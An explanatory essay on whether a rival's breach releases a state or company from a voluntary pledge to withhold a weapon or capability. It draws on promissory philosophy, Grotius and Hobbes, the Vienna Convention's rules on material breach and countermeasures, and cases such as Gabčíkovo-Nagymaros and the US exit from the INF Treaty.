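# When a rival's breach releases a party from a voluntary pledge to withhold a capability

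## What does it mean for a rival's breach to release a party from a pledge?

States and companies sometimes publicly pledge not to use, test, deploy or develop something that would give them an advantage. The pledge may be a standalone declaration, a response to a similar declaration by another party, or part of a treaty. Under a no-first-use pledge, a state may still use a weapon once an enemy has used it, whereas a state that renounces a weapon gives it up whatever others do. A moratorium is a declared pause, usually without a treaty. Governments have made pledges about poison gas and nuclear tests, and AI developers have included similar ones in their safety policies. When a rival breaks a matching pledge, they all face the question of whether the breach releases them from their own.

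A rival commits a breach when it violates an undertaking it gave. A party is released when its own pledge no longer binds it. This differs from having a good reason to break a pledge that still binds, though a speaker defending a new weapon can easily conflate the two.

### What A might claim

Suppose two neighbouring states, A and B, each declare that they will not deploy a weapon, W. Three years later, B deploys one. A's government now wants to deploy its own W on the border, and its foreign ministry could defend the decision in four ways.

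Release could mean that the pledge no longer binds. In that case A wrongs nobody by deploying, has nothing to apologise for and may keep its W permanently. The philosopher David Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, argues that an obligation does more than add a reason to be weighed against others. It also requires a person to disregard certain considerations entirely. Someone who has promised to go on holiday with a friend, for example, should not weigh up a more attractive invitation that arrives later. But the promise does not rule out considering an injury. If the injury is bad enough to justify staying at home, the promise ceases to bind and the friend is not wronged. Whether A's pledge still binds therefore depends largely on whether B's deployment is more like the injury or the invitation. The military usefulness of W seems like the invitation, since A knew about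 it when it gave the pledge. Exposure to a neighbour's W may be closer to the injury.

The ministry could also concede that the pledge binds but argue that other reasons outweigh it. Owens quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who saw no contradiction in having an obligation to do something and concluding that one ought not to do it. A parent who breaks a lunch date to collect a child from school may be right to do so but still lets the friend down, so guilt, apology and forgiveness remain appropriate. A government that argues this way admits that it owes the recipient of its pledge something, at least an explanation. But B, unlike the friends in Owens's examples, has done wrong, and that may change what A owes B.

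A more limited defence is that A may temporarily suspend its pledge to bring B back to its own, which lawyers call a countermeasure. The International Law Commission (2001), the United Nations body that codifies international law, described countermeasures as departures from an obligation that still exists, justified only until they achieve their purpose. The injured state must first call on the other to comply and offer to negotiate. It may act only against the wrongdoer and must, as far as possible, choose steps that it can reverse. If A deployed W to close a military gap and meant to keep it even after B had complied, the deployment would not qualify, because its purpose would not be to restore B's compliance.

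Finally, the ministry could deny that A ever owed restraint in these circumstances. On this view, A pledged not to deploy W only as long as B did not, and B has now deployed it, so A is not breaking its pledge. The condition need not appear in the text. The philosophers Riedener and Schwind argue in *The Point of Promises* that a promise has a "point", the reason for acting that the promisor communicates to the promisee, openly or through the context, and that the duty ends when that reason no longer holds. In one of their examples, Leo promises Karen a model ship because she collects them. She then loses interest, sells the collection and asks for the ship as kindling, and Leo no longer has to give it to her.

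This helps A less than it seems to, because Riedener and Schwind hold that the reason must be a reason to act for the promisee's sake. If A offered restraint so that both countries could do without expensive border defences, B's deployment has destroyed that prospect. But if A offered it only to spare B's cities from W, those cities benefit from A's restraint as much as before, and A still has that reason despite B's misconduct.

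These defences lead to different results if B dismantles its W a year later. If A claimed release, it can keep its own W unless it makes a new pledge. If A claimed only that the danger outweighed its pledge, the pledge binds it again as the danger passes. If A suspended its pledge, it has to end the suspension once B has stopped its breach and repaired the harm. If A relied on an implied condition, the result depends on what A is taken to have meant. "So long as B does not" restores the restraint, while "until B does" ends it permanently.

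### How A gave its pledge

A's declaration might read simply "A will not deploy W", and such a sentence can be legally binding. Under the International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006), a public declaration that shows the will to be bound may create legal obligations, and the states concerned may rely on it and demand that the declaring state respect it. The leading example is France's 1974 undertaking to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, which it made without signing an agreement with anyone. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, found that a series of French statements, including a presidential communiqué, a diplomatic note and remarks at a press conference, together formed a single commitment.

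A is in a weak position if its declaration is unconditional and does not mention breach. The Commission prohibits only arbitrary revocation. Its considerations for judging whether a revocation is arbitrary include any terms in the declaration about revoking it, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have changed fundamentally. A would have to argue that B's deployment is a fundamental change of circumstances, a ground the Commission confines within strict limits. A gets some help from the rule that doubts about a declaration's scope must be resolved restrictively, but the text comes first, and "A will not deploy W" leaves little doubt. A might do better to argue that it never intended to be legally bound. The Court has accepted that argument about other declarations, though it would not remove any moral obligation.

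With a release clause, the pledge becomes "A will not deploy W unless B does", and B's deployment frees A on A's own terms. Some states attached such conditions, called reservations, when they joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925 against gas and germ warfare. NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, a reference page from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, says these reservations helped to turn it into a no-first-use agreement. A release clause can still leave questions open. If it covers deployment and B only tests W, the natural inference is that A remains bound, because A could have included testing and did not. The clause also doesn't settle whether B's deployment of one W frees A to deploy a hundred.

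A and B might instead have given their pledges in exchange for each other. In that case, if the pledges don't say what happens after a breach, A is in the stronger position. In commercial law, Trans-Lex's *Principle of simultaneous performance; right to withhold performance* allows each party to a contract to hold back until the other offers to perform, provided that one obligation depends on the other. According to Trans-Lex's commentary, whether it does is a matter of interpretation, but core obligations exchanged directly for one another always qualify. A party can't hold back over a slight default, because that would be contrary to good faith.

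It is less clear how far states have the same right to withhold performance. In a case the International Court of Justice decided in 2011, Greece claimed this right as a general principle of international law. Simma remarked in *Separate opinion of Judge Simma* that Greece had "conveniently" also found the conditions for this right less rigid than those for suspending a treaty. Treaty law has its own rule for material breach, which means an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. A right to withhold performance does not by itself end a treaty. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project*, a 1997 judgment on a treaty between Hungary and Slovakia, the Court held that the treaty remained in force until the two states agreed to end it, even though neither had complied.

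The invented case leaves open whether the two matching declarations are an exchange or separate acts that happen to coincide. Under the Commission's principles, one would look at the wording, the circumstances and the reactions of other states. The case for an exchange is good if B announced its pledge a day after A's, in the same terms and after months of talks, but poor if B announced it two years later and never mentioned A.

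### What B did

A is in the strongest position when B has broken a pledge that matched A's own, because each of the four defences is then at least arguable. If B never gave a pledge, its W is just as dangerous, but B has committed no breach. A therefore cannot take a countermeasure, because the International Law Commission requires a prior wrongful act. Nor can A complain that B ignored its example, because a state's declaration places no obligation on others unless they clearly accept it. A can still invoke a release clause, which may cover lawful as well as unlawful conduct, or argue that the new danger outweighs its pledge. The same applies if B keeps a pledge about W but deploys another weapon that does the same job. A also remains free to use retorsion, which means unfriendly steps that break no obligation, such as withdrawing voluntary aid.

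Preparation is a harder case. If B has started building launch sites but has not deployed anything, it has not broken a pledge against deployment. Thomas Hobbes would still have released A at this point. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), he held that where no common power can enforce a covenant and both sides have still to perform, any reasonable suspicion makes it void. The suspicion must rest on something that happened after the agreement, either a new fact or some other sign that the other side will not perform. Launch sites that A already knew about would therefore not count, but new ones might. States have no common power above them, so Hobbes's rule would make pledges fragile between the parties that distrust each other most. A could respond more mildly by building launch sites of its own, which its pledge also allows, without being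 released.

A's only evidence that B has deployed may be a satellite picture of something under a tarpaulin. If A deploys in response and the object turns out to be a crane, A has acted on a false alarm. The International Law Commission puts that risk on A, since a state that takes countermeasures does so "at its peril" and may incur responsibility if it has misjudged the facts. For Riedener and Schwind, deliberation and blame both depend on what the promisee could reasonably believe, on the promisor's evidence, about whether the reason for the promise still holds. On this view A cannot rely on a private conviction, but it may escape blame for honestly misreading strong evidence. A government might therefore be blameless in deploying and still be legally responsible for it. A release clause that reads "unless B deploys" would not protect A, because it depends on whether B actually deployed,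 whatever A believed.

### What A gave up

A party can withhold a weapon at different stages, by pledging not to use it, deploy it, test it, or develop it at all. The Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas but, as NTI notes, not its development, production or stockpiling, so a state could keep a stockpile ready to retaliate. A state that had given up development would have to develop the weapon before it could respond in kind.

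Suppose capability W would take either A or B six years to develop, one year to test and six months to deploy. If both gave up only deployment, and A discovers B's breach once W is already in place, A trails by six months. If both gave up development, and B works in secret until W is in place, A trails by seven and a half years. If A instead discovers the work after a month, it trails by a month. A similarly long gap can open without any secrecy if A gave up development but B gave up only deployment. A party that has given up development therefore gains the most from catching a breach early, and is the most tempted to treat preparation or suspicion as a breach.

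Rivals seldom develop a capability equally fast. A state with few engineers and no test range may need twice as long to build W, while one whose ally already has W has less need to hurry. The kind of advantage B would gain also matters. If B could use its first W to stop A from ever deploying one, a six-month delay might shut A out permanently. A would lose little by waiting if B would only have more of them for a while.

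The stage also limits which defence A can use. Countermeasures in the International Law Commission's sense exclude force, so firing W at B could never be one. (Lawyers treat belligerent reprisals separately. These are otherwise unlawful acts in war that are meant to make an enemy stop its own violations.) Deployment fits the demand for reversible steps fairly well, because A can return a W to its depot. Development and testing fit it less well, because A's engineers keep the knowledge they gain.

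### What an answer has to settle

Whether B's breach releases A depends partly on who received A's pledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that promissory obligations are owed only to those who were promised. If A addressed its declaration to the whole world, as France did in 1974, then C and D can also hold A to it, and it is hard to see how B's misconduct alone could cancel what A owes them. The International Law Commission takes a similar position on countermeasures, which excuse A towards B but leave it answerable to any third state whose rights it infringes.

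Whether B's breach releases A depends on what B broke and how certain the breach is. An obsolete W that B withdrew after a week might be too slight a breach to justify much. Someone also has to bear the harm from a false alarm, and a rule that puts all of it on A will make A slower to respond to real breaches.

A is not necessarily limited to answering B's one W with one of its own, because the Commission declined to confine countermeasures to the obligation that the other side broke. It reasoned that such a limit would reward a state for outrages that the injured state should not commit in return. It did think a reply in the same field was more likely to be proportionate.

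A pledge can still bind a party that has acted against it once. Riedener and Schwind describe a father who promises his children to give up tobacco and then smokes a few cigarettes at a party. He still has a duty not to smoke any more, because the reason for the promise, the health of his lungs, remains. Likewise, if A's reason for giving up W remains, deploying W once in response to B's deployment would not free A to deploy it again.

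## Does a promise lapse when the other side breaks its own?

One argument for releasing A is that its promise always depended on B keeping its own. In *On the Law of War and Peace*, an early and influential treatise on international law, Hugo Grotius (1625) reads the articles of an agreement as conditions of one another, as though each side had said it would do its part if the other did. If B then deploys W, A can deploy it too without breaking its promise. Strictly, Grotius adds, A has no obligation to be released from in these circumstances, because it promised to withhold W only if B did. This is the foreign ministry's defence from an implied condition, and Grotius applies it to any agreement unless the parties provide otherwise.

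Grotius applies the rule severely. He refuses to rank the articles of a peace treaty by importance, since anything the parties included ought to matter enough to keep. Commercial law, by contrast, does not let a party withhold performance over a slight default. Under Grotius's rule, two states could lose a ban on W over a late inspection report. He therefore advises them to state in the treaty that a breach of the minor articles does not end the peace, or that they must go to arbitration before resorting to arms. In his chapter on treaties, he likewise allows the parties to agree that trifling failures will not end the whole agreement.

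Grotius lets the injured party decide whether a breach ends the agreement. If the agreement ended automatically, B could free itself by breaking it, and Grotius holds that nobody escapes an obligation by acting against it. Even a clause declaring the treaty broken in such a case exists for the innocent side's benefit. The injured party may keep the peace if it wishes, as the Roman general Scipio did after repeated Carthaginian treachery. Grotius admires a king who kept his oath not to harm an ally even after the ally had wronged him, but he considers this noble rather than required. A may therefore hold B to the agreement or treat it as over. It can hardly do both, because once A deploys its own W, it has failed the condition on which B's restraint depends.

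### Faith with enemies and pirates

A rival's general untrustworthiness is a weaker ground for release than its breach. In *De officiis*, his treatise on duty from 44 BC, Cicero praised Regulus, a Roman commander whom the Carthaginians captured and sent home on parole to negotiate an exchange of prisoners. Regulus urged the Senate to refuse the exchange, then kept his promise to return and died under torture. But Cicero thought that the duty to keep a promise to an enemy did not extend to pirates, who were not regular enemies and with whom, in the words that Grotius quotes, "there is no bond of good faith".

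Grotius rejects the exception. He points out that Pompey ended much of his war against the pirates by promising them their lives and somewhere to live. He argues that pirates can acquire a right from a promise because they are human beings, and that someone who knowingly bargains with a criminal has agreed to overlook the crimes for the purposes of that bargain. When the Roman general Flamininus reproached Nabis, the ruler of Sparta, for being a tyrant, Nabis replied that he was the same man Flamininus had made the alliance with.

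Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), argues similarly against people who would keep no faith with heretics or habitual promise-breakers. If a man's fault is enough to cancel an agreement with him, it should have been enough to prevent the agreement. So if A knew when it gave its pledge that B had cheated C over fishing rights, A can't cite that later as grounds for release. B's deployment of W is different because it breaks the undertaking A was relying on. This distinction explains how Grotius can insist on keeping faith with the faithless and, in the next section of the same chapter, excuse a party whose partner has defaulted.

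A party may be free to abandon an agreement that its rival has broken, but the breach doesn't justify signing a new agreement as a trick. The Roman commander Galba made a treaty with the Lusitanians, who had broken earlier treaties, and then slaughtered them. Grotius cites the historian Appian's judgment that Galba had answered treachery with treachery in a manner unworthy of Rome.

Hobbes would release A on mere suspicion if neither side has performed yet, because whoever performs first puts himself in his enemy's hands, and nobody can give up the right to defend his life. But once one side has performed, Hobbes argues that it is unreasonable for the other to cheat, even if it would gain by cheating. If B had scrapped its stock of W first, trusting A to follow, A could not use suspicion as an excuse. Continuing restraint fits neither case exactly, since B has already held back for three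 years but must still hold back tomorrow. A's suspicion might excuse it from further restraint, but not from giving B anything it had promised in return for those three years.

Grotius requires more than suspicion, but he counts some preparations as breaches. Under a treaty of friendship, a state breaks the peace if it builds border fortresses to do harm, or raises an unusual number of troops clearly meant for use against the other party. B's launch sites might count as a breach if the two states had promised each other friendship.

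### Two promises or one agreement

When neither side has written a condition into its promise, it is unclear what would make one promise conditional on the other. In *Joint Commitment*, the philosopher Margaret Gilbert traces the link between the parties' duties to a joint commitment, which she argues is at the core of an agreement. She has long denied that an agreement is an exchange of promises. In some typical agreements, she says, the parties' obligations begin together, depend on each other and are unconditional, and no exchange of promises has all of these features.

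Suppose now that states A and B each own a W and try to disarm by exchanging promises. If each promises outright to scrap its W, each must do so whatever the other does. If B keeps its W, A has a grievance but must still scrap its own. If each instead promises to scrap its W provided the other does, the duties depend on each other, but both states could keep their weapons forever without breaking a promise, which is not what people mean by an agreement to disarm. A could also say that its promise takes effect once B has made one. But after B has made its promise, A is bound even if B breaks it, just as with outright promises.

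The parties to a joint commitment decide together and bind themselves to a single commitment in which each has a part. Because they made it together, neither can undo it alone. It seems to follow that B's deployment violates the commitment without dissolving it, and that B cannot insist on A's part while refusing its own. A may demand that B return to what they decided, or treat the decision as abandoned. Gilbert's account reaches roughly the same conclusion as Grotius's, without adding a condition that nobody stated.

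A defender of the traditional view could answer that promises made side by side are not an exchange, because in an exchange each party gives its promise for the other's. *Agreement as Joint Promise* (2011) still explains agreements in terms of promises, and holds that the parties' promises depend on each other through their motives. Each party promises because she believes that she will promise if and only if the other does, and each is aware of this. That explains why A would not have promised without B, but showing that A need not perform when B breaks her promise takes a further argument.

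The difference matters most for parallel pledges. If the matching declarations came out of talks, A and B arguably made a joint decision, however they announced it. If the declarations merely coincided, A and B made no joint decision, and A did not give its pledge in return for B's. A is then still bound by its pledge after B's breach, unless A's words or evident purpose made the pledge conditional.

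This has an odd result. A state that bargained for restraint can leave when its partner cheats, while one that offered restraint freely may have to keep it up. Yet A asked for nothing in return for the free pledge, so B's breach does not deprive it of anything it was promised as the price. A could also have protected itself by adding "unless B does". (Whether such a declaration binds A in law is a separate matter.)

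### Who holds the claim

So far B has been the only party to whom A owes anything. Hobbes holds that people are freed from covenants by performing them or by being forgiven, and he describes forgiveness as returning the right that the promise gave. B can return only its own right. If B told A to deploy, A would not wrong B by deploying. B's secret deployment does not give that permission, since B would presumably prefer A to remain without W. But B does lose its standing to complain by cheating. Like a waiver, that loss affects only what A owes B and leaves any obligations to others in place.

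Grotius draws the same boundary when he discusses setting one debt against another. If B has harmed A or owes it something, A may withhold an equivalent amount of what it promised B, even if it made that promise in a separate agreement. But A may not infringe a third party's rights by doing so.

Suppose that A also gave its pledge to C, an ally, and that C closed its own W programme as a result. B's breach does not cancel C's claim, just as a builder cheated by a supplier still owes the client the work. A has to ask C to release it. C may agree quickly if B's new weapon can reach its cities, but it may refuse if A's deployment would make its ports a target.

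But C can claim only what A promised it. If A told C that it would hold back as long as B did, B's deployment also ends C's claim, and C knew of that risk when it closed its programme. Third parties' claims therefore matter most when the pledge was unconditional. If A, B and C made a single joint commitment, Gilbert's account suggests that A would still need C's agreement to abandon it, because C helped make it.

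A pledge to the public raises a further problem, since nobody can waive a claim on behalf of the whole world. A's citizens might release their government through a parliamentary vote, but that vote could not waive the claims of people in C or D. It is also doubtful that everyone who hears a public announcement acquires a claim.

Hobbes offers a way to narrow the group. He thinks that a bare statement about the future, such as "tomorrow I will give", does not bind the speaker to give, but that someone who offers a prize for a race is bound, because he would not have let the runners run if he had not meant it. By the same reasoning, A's announcement that it will not deploy W may bind A to those it knowingly let act on the announcement. These would include C, which closed its programme, and a border town that let A build a radar station because A had said it would not deploy W.

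A's deployment could also hurt people to whom A promised nothing. In one of Hobbes's examples, a master orders his servant to give money to a stranger and the servant doesn't. The stranger goes without the money, but the servant has wronged only the master, whom he had promised to obey. Similarly, a fisherman in D who has never heard of A's pledge might lose his fishing grounds to A's missile range. He cannot complain that A broke a promise to him, though A may have wronged him in some other way.

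### Duties older than the pledge

A pledge may repeat a duty that A already had. Hobbes says that when someone vows to do what natural law commands, the law binds them and the vow adds nothing. Grotius makes a related distinction between treaties that rest only on natural law and treaties that add to it. A promise not to plunder a neighbour is the first kind, while a promise not to build forts near its border is the second.

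One way to tell whether the pledge created A's duty is to ask whether A would have done wrong by deploying W before making any pledge. If W is a short-range missile that any state may station on its own soil, the pledge created the whole duty, and the duty ends with it. If W is a gas that drifts into villages, A already had a duty to the villagers not to gas them. B's breach might end the pledge, but it would not end that duty unless the rules of war are themselves a contract between the warring sides.

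Many pledges both clarify an existing duty and add to it. Suppose A promised D never to test W above ground, because the fallout would reach D's farmland. A already had some duty not to poison the farmland, but the two governments could have disagreed about how much fallout was too much. The pledge set the limit at zero. If the pledge lapses, they can dispute the limit again, but A's earlier duty still restricts its testing.

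How much a state still owes its rival after a pledge lapses depends on how much one thinks states owed each other before the pledge. Hobbes holds that no act is unjust where there has been no covenant, and he describes kings as facing each other like gladiators, weapons pointed. A ministry that relied on him would have few earlier duties, while one that relied on Grotius would have many more, since he thinks that even enemies and pirates share in the law of nature.

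### Does restraint reward the cheat?

This may seem perverse to a government that has kept its word. B has W and A does not. If C can hold A to its pledge, B keeps benefiting from A's restraint even though it no longer has any right to it, and other states will notice that B gained by cheating. Hobbes argues that people should give up a freedom when others do so too, but that nobody has to give it up alone and "expose himself to prey".

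B has treated A unfairly, and A can demand that B dismantle its W, claim compensation and withdraw any aid it gives voluntarily. But C has not treated A unfairly. If A makes up its losses by breaking its promise to C, then C suffers for B's cheating. C may also be poorly placed to bear the harm, having closed its own programme because it trusted A.

A more lenient rule might not discourage cheats either. Grotius quotes Seneca's view that it is better to reject a few people's good excuses than to let everyone try any excuse. If one state's breach freed all other states from their promises to anyone, a government that already wanted to deploy W would only need to find a breach somewhere.

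The reply is less convincing if B's weapon threatens A's survival. Hobbes thinks that nobody can validly promise not to defend himself, and C could hardly have understood A to be accepting its own destruction. But that excuse comes from the danger, so A would have it even if B had never given a pledge, and it covers only what A needs for its defence. If shelters or air defences would protect A well enough, A still owes C the restraint it promised.

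## When does international law let a state stop complying?

Grotius would have let A end its agreement with B over a breach of any article, however minor. Modern treaty law gives A less freedom. Governments agreed the main rules in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. The United States and France have never become parties, but courts treat much of the Convention as custom, which also binds states that haven't joined it. Under Article 42, a state may end or suspend a treaty only on a ground that appears in the treaty itself or in the Convention, so A can't simply announce that B's conduct has made their treaty obsolete.

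### Material breach

Suppose A and B are the only parties to a treaty against deploying W. Under Article 60, if B commits a material breach, A may cite it as a ground for ending the treaty or suspending all or part of it. The treaty stays in force until A acts, as under Grotius's rule.

Unless B repudiates the treaty outright, its breach is material only if it violates an essential provision. This depends on the importance of the provision, not the size of the violation. If B deploys one obsolete W for a week, it has violated the central provision, and A can probably invoke the breach. If B files its yearly list of missile stocks late for a decade, A probably can't, unless the lists are A's main way of detecting violations. Shutting out inspectors may well be a material breach even if the state has nothing to hide.

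Suppose ten states have joined the ban. If B deploys W, the other nine may agree unanimously to suspend or terminate the treaty, either towards B alone or among all ten. A state specially affected by the breach, such as A, which borders B, may act without the others, but it may only suspend the treaty, and only between itself and B. A could do this with a trade treaty by raising its tariffs on B's goods while keeping them low for C. But it can't suspend the ban on W towards B alone, because any missile it deploys against B is also one it promised C not to deploy.

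Article 60 therefore has a special rule for treaties where one party's material breach "radically changes the position of every party". Any party except the one in breach may then suspend the treaty with respect to itself. Disarmament is the standard example, because each state gives up the weapon on the understanding that the others will too. Under this rule A could deploy W without wronging C, and D could do the same even if B's missiles can't reach D.

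C therefore has a weaker claim to A's restraint under such a treaty than under a separate promise, because C accepted a treaty that any party may suspend when another cheats. B's one obsolete W may be a material breach, but it would hardly change every party's position radically. Even if it did, A couldn't leave the treaty permanently on this ground unless the eight other innocent parties agreed.

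Article 60 also makes an exception for provisions that protect people in treaties of a humanitarian character, especially provisions that forbid reprisals against them. The International Law Commission records that governments added the exception at the Vienna conference by 88 votes to none, with seven abstentions. If B tortures its prisoners, A can't suspend the treaty on prisoners and torture B's soldiers in return. How far the exception covers weapons is less clear. A limit on missile ranges mainly protects states from each other, whereas a ban on gas also protects the people who would breathe it. A state released from a treaty still has any duties it holds under other international law, as Article 43 confirms.

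A can lose its right to respond if it waits too long. Under Article 45, a state that knows of a breach can no longer invoke that breach if the state has expressly agreed that the treaty continues or if its conduct amounts to acquiescence. If A discovers B's deployment and keeps exchanging inspectors for years without complaint, B can argue that A has accepted that the treaty continues. A can avoid this by protesting early, even if it hasn't decided how to respond.

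### Notice and delay

Before acting, A must notify the other parties in writing of what it proposes to do and why. Article 65 gives them at least three months to object, except in cases of special urgency. If nobody objects, A may go ahead. If B objects, as governments accused of cheating usually do, the parties must seek a settlement by peaceful means such as negotiation or arbitration.

If the parties have found no solution twelve months after the objection, either may ask the UN Secretary-General to begin conciliation. Each side appoints two conciliators, and those four choose a fifth. The conciliators can make recommendations, but these aren't binding. In the invented case, A needs six months to deploy W, so it could have W in place long before the conciliators first meet. The procedure makes it harder for a state to leave hastily on weak evidence, but it also gives a state that really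 is cheating time to extend its lead.

A still has some flexibility. It can plead special urgency, and if B demands performance or accuses A of a violation, A can give its notice in reply. Under Article 68, A can also revoke the notice at any time before it takes effect, so a government can use notice as a warning and withdraw it if the rival complies.

### Changed circumstances

If B never joined the treaty, or deployed a different weapon that does the same job, A has no breach to invoke. A might instead invoke Article 62, on fundamental changes of circumstances, which doesn't require a breach. But A would have to prove that the parties did not foresee the change, that the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and that the change radically transforms what A still has to do.

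Even a rival's cheating fits these conditions badly. Parties that provide for inspections have plainly foreseen that someone might cheat. A's remaining obligation, to leave W undeployed, also looks the same as before, though meeting it has become more dangerous. A could argue that restraint is a different undertaking when its neighbour is armed. That describes A's predicament fairly, but judges have been wary of this ground, and A would do better to rely on Article 60 where it can. Article 62 does at least bar a state, in this case B, from invoking a change that results from its own breach.

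### Suspension, release and countermeasures

If A terminates the treaty, Article 70 releases both parties from any further duty to perform it. Existing claims survive, so A can still seek compensation for B's breach. If A suspends the treaty, Article 72 frees it only during the suspension, and A must avoid acts tending to obstruct the treaty's resumption. A might station a few Ws on trucks, but it probably could not demolish the inspection posts or promise an ally a permanent missile base. Article 60 sets no date or event that ends a suspension. If B returns to compliance, good faith gives A a strong reason to resume, but the two governments could easily disagree about when B has done so.

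A countermeasure leaves the obligation in force. The rules on countermeasures are in Articles 49 to 54 of the International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The Articles are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them as evidence of customary international law.

Article 49 allows A to seek compliance and repair of the harm, but never to punish B. A may therefore keep up pressure after B has withdrawn its W if B still refuses compensation. If B has stopped and paid, the International Law Commission thinks it highly unlikely that A could properly continue just to obtain an apology or a similar gesture.

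Under Article 52, A must call on B to comply, announce its countermeasure and offer to negotiate, but it needn't wait the three months set by the treaty rules. It may skip the announcement and offer if it has to act urgently to preserve its rights. It must suspend the countermeasure if B has stopped the wrongful act and the dispute is before a court that can bind them both.

Article 51 requires a response commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights at stake. The response need not match the injury exactly. In the *Air Services* arbitration, France had refused to let an American airline switch to a different-sized aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast. The US government responded by ordering the suspension of all Air France flights to Los Angeles. The arbitrators accepted this as proportionate, although the two restrictions were not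 equivalent.

Article 50 bars A from suspending certain obligations, whatever B has done. A must still refrain from threatening or using force, respect fundamental human rights, obey humanitarian rules against reprisals and comply with peremptory norms, the few rules that states can't override even by treaty. It must also respect the inviolability of B's diplomats and any procedure the two states have agreed on for settling the dispute. The International Law Commission defends the protection of diplomats on the grounds that governments most need to talk when their relations are bad, and that diplomats would otherwise become hostages for their own state's conduct. By the same reasoning, A can't boycott a complaints commission as a countermeasure if the treaty on W provides for one.

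A countermeasure excuses A only towards B, so it is of limited use for a ban with many parties. The special rule in Article 60 lets A suspend its duty towards all the parties, but A must then show a radical change in everyone's position, which is a stricter test.

### Two failed defences

The International Court of Justice applied several of these rules in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped its part of the work in 1989, and Czechoslovakia began building a substitute on its own territory. In May 1992, Hungary declared the treaty terminated, citing the substitute as a material breach. Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river into its own canal that October.

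The Court held that Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the river, not when it built the works for the diversion. Hungary had therefore given notice of termination too early, and the notice period was only six days. Hungary had also prejudiced its right to terminate, because its own earlier breach had helped to bring about Czechoslovakia's. The Court rejected Hungary's argument from changed circumstances, holding that the end of communism and the project's reduced profitability had not radically transformed the remaining obligations.

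Slovakia, Czechoslovakia's successor, also failed in its defence that the diversion was a countermeasure. The Court accepted that the diversion was a response to a wrongful act by Hungary, but found it disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of a fair share of the river. The treaty therefore still bound both states.

The judgment weakens A's case if A has only seen B building launch sites, because a ban on deployment alone doesn't forbid building them. If A deploys W first, A becomes the wrongdoer, and B might cite A's deployment as the reason for its own.

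The Court's 2011 judgment on the Interim Accord concerned a breach that had ended before the other side acted. In 1995 Greece had promised not to object to its northern neighbour joining international organisations, provided it joined under the provisional name "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". In 2008 Greece objected to the neighbour joining NATO. Greece argued that the neighbour's breaches entitled it to withhold performance or, alternatively, that its objection was justified as a suspension of the accord for material breach or as a countermeasure.

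The judges found only one breach by the neighbour, an army regiment's use of a symbol that the accord prohibited, and that use had stopped in 2004. Greece couldn't show that its objection in 2008 was a response to the breach. The Court therefore rejected the plea without deciding whether states have a general right to withhold performance when the other side hasn't performed. It also found that the breach was not material and that Greece could not have been trying to stop conduct that had already ended. By fifteen votes to one, it held that Greece had broken the accord.

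A government that wants W for other reasons therefore gains little by looking for an old violation by B. It needs a serious enough breach and must show that it is responding to that breach.

### Pledges outside treaties

Article 60 doesn't apply if A simply declared that it would not deploy W, because A and B then have no treaty for B to breach. The declaration may still bind A. In *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), the ICJ held that France was bound by its undertaking to stop atmospheric tests.

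Australia asked France for an assurance in January 1973 and did not receive one. In June 1974 the French president's office announced that France would be "in a position" to move to underground explosions after that summer's tests. Australia's Attorney-General told the ICJ that this was not a firm and binding undertaking, and further French statements had not changed his mind by September. The Court held that France's statements were binding and that, because Australia had obtained what it sought, there was nothing left to decide. A government can therefore bind itself with a statement that the state most concerned considers too weak to be binding.

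France received nothing in return, and the Court did not require it to. The form of the statement doesn't matter much either. The International Law Commission accepts oral declarations, and says presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can bind their states because of the office they hold. Other officials can do so within their own fields if they have authority. The declaration still has to be clear and specific.

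Pledges between rivals may also fail to bind because the rivals could have signed a treaty instead. In the *Frontier Dispute* case of 1986, the Court had to decide whether a public remark by Mali's president bound Mali to accept a mediation commission's findings on its border with Burkina Faso. It held that the remark did not, partly because the two states could easily have made an ordinary reciprocal agreement and had not done so. If A and B likewise chose matching declarations over a treaty, a court might conclude that neither intended to be legally bound. A's pledge would then impose no legal obligation, whether or not B breached its own. The argument is weaker if A addressed its pledge to the whole world, as France did.

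If the declaration does bind A, principle 10 of the International Law Commission's guiding principles forbids only arbitrary revocation, and the Commission describes its list of relevant considerations as open-ended. A could therefore argue that revocation after a serious breach by B is not arbitrary, even if the breach doesn't meet the strict test for changed circumstances. This argument seems sound against B, which has little standing to complain, but weaker against C if C closed its own programme relying on A's word. The principles don't set a notice period, but A would strengthen its case by explaining the breach, consulting C and allowing time for a reply.

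### The American exit from the INF Treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied that the missile could fly far enough to violate the treaty. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) cites a 2019 *Wall Street Journal* report that the United States had told its allies Russia had deployed four battalions of the missile.

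On 4 December 2018 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and gave it 60 days to return to compliance. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia announced its own suspension, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

If the American allegation was true, the breach was clearly material, since the treaty existed to eliminate such missiles. The United States stayed in the treaty for more than four years after its accusation, but it had not acquiesced, because it protested throughout. Its sixty days' notice was more questionable, because Article 65 sets three months, and Russia objected. The United States was not a party to the Vienna Convention, so the three months could apply to it only as custom. In the Danube case, the Court recorded that Hungary and Slovakia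 both accepted the procedure as generally reflecting custom, but it did not itself find that it did. American lawyers could reply that the two governments had already discussed the missile for years, including in the treaty's own verification commission.

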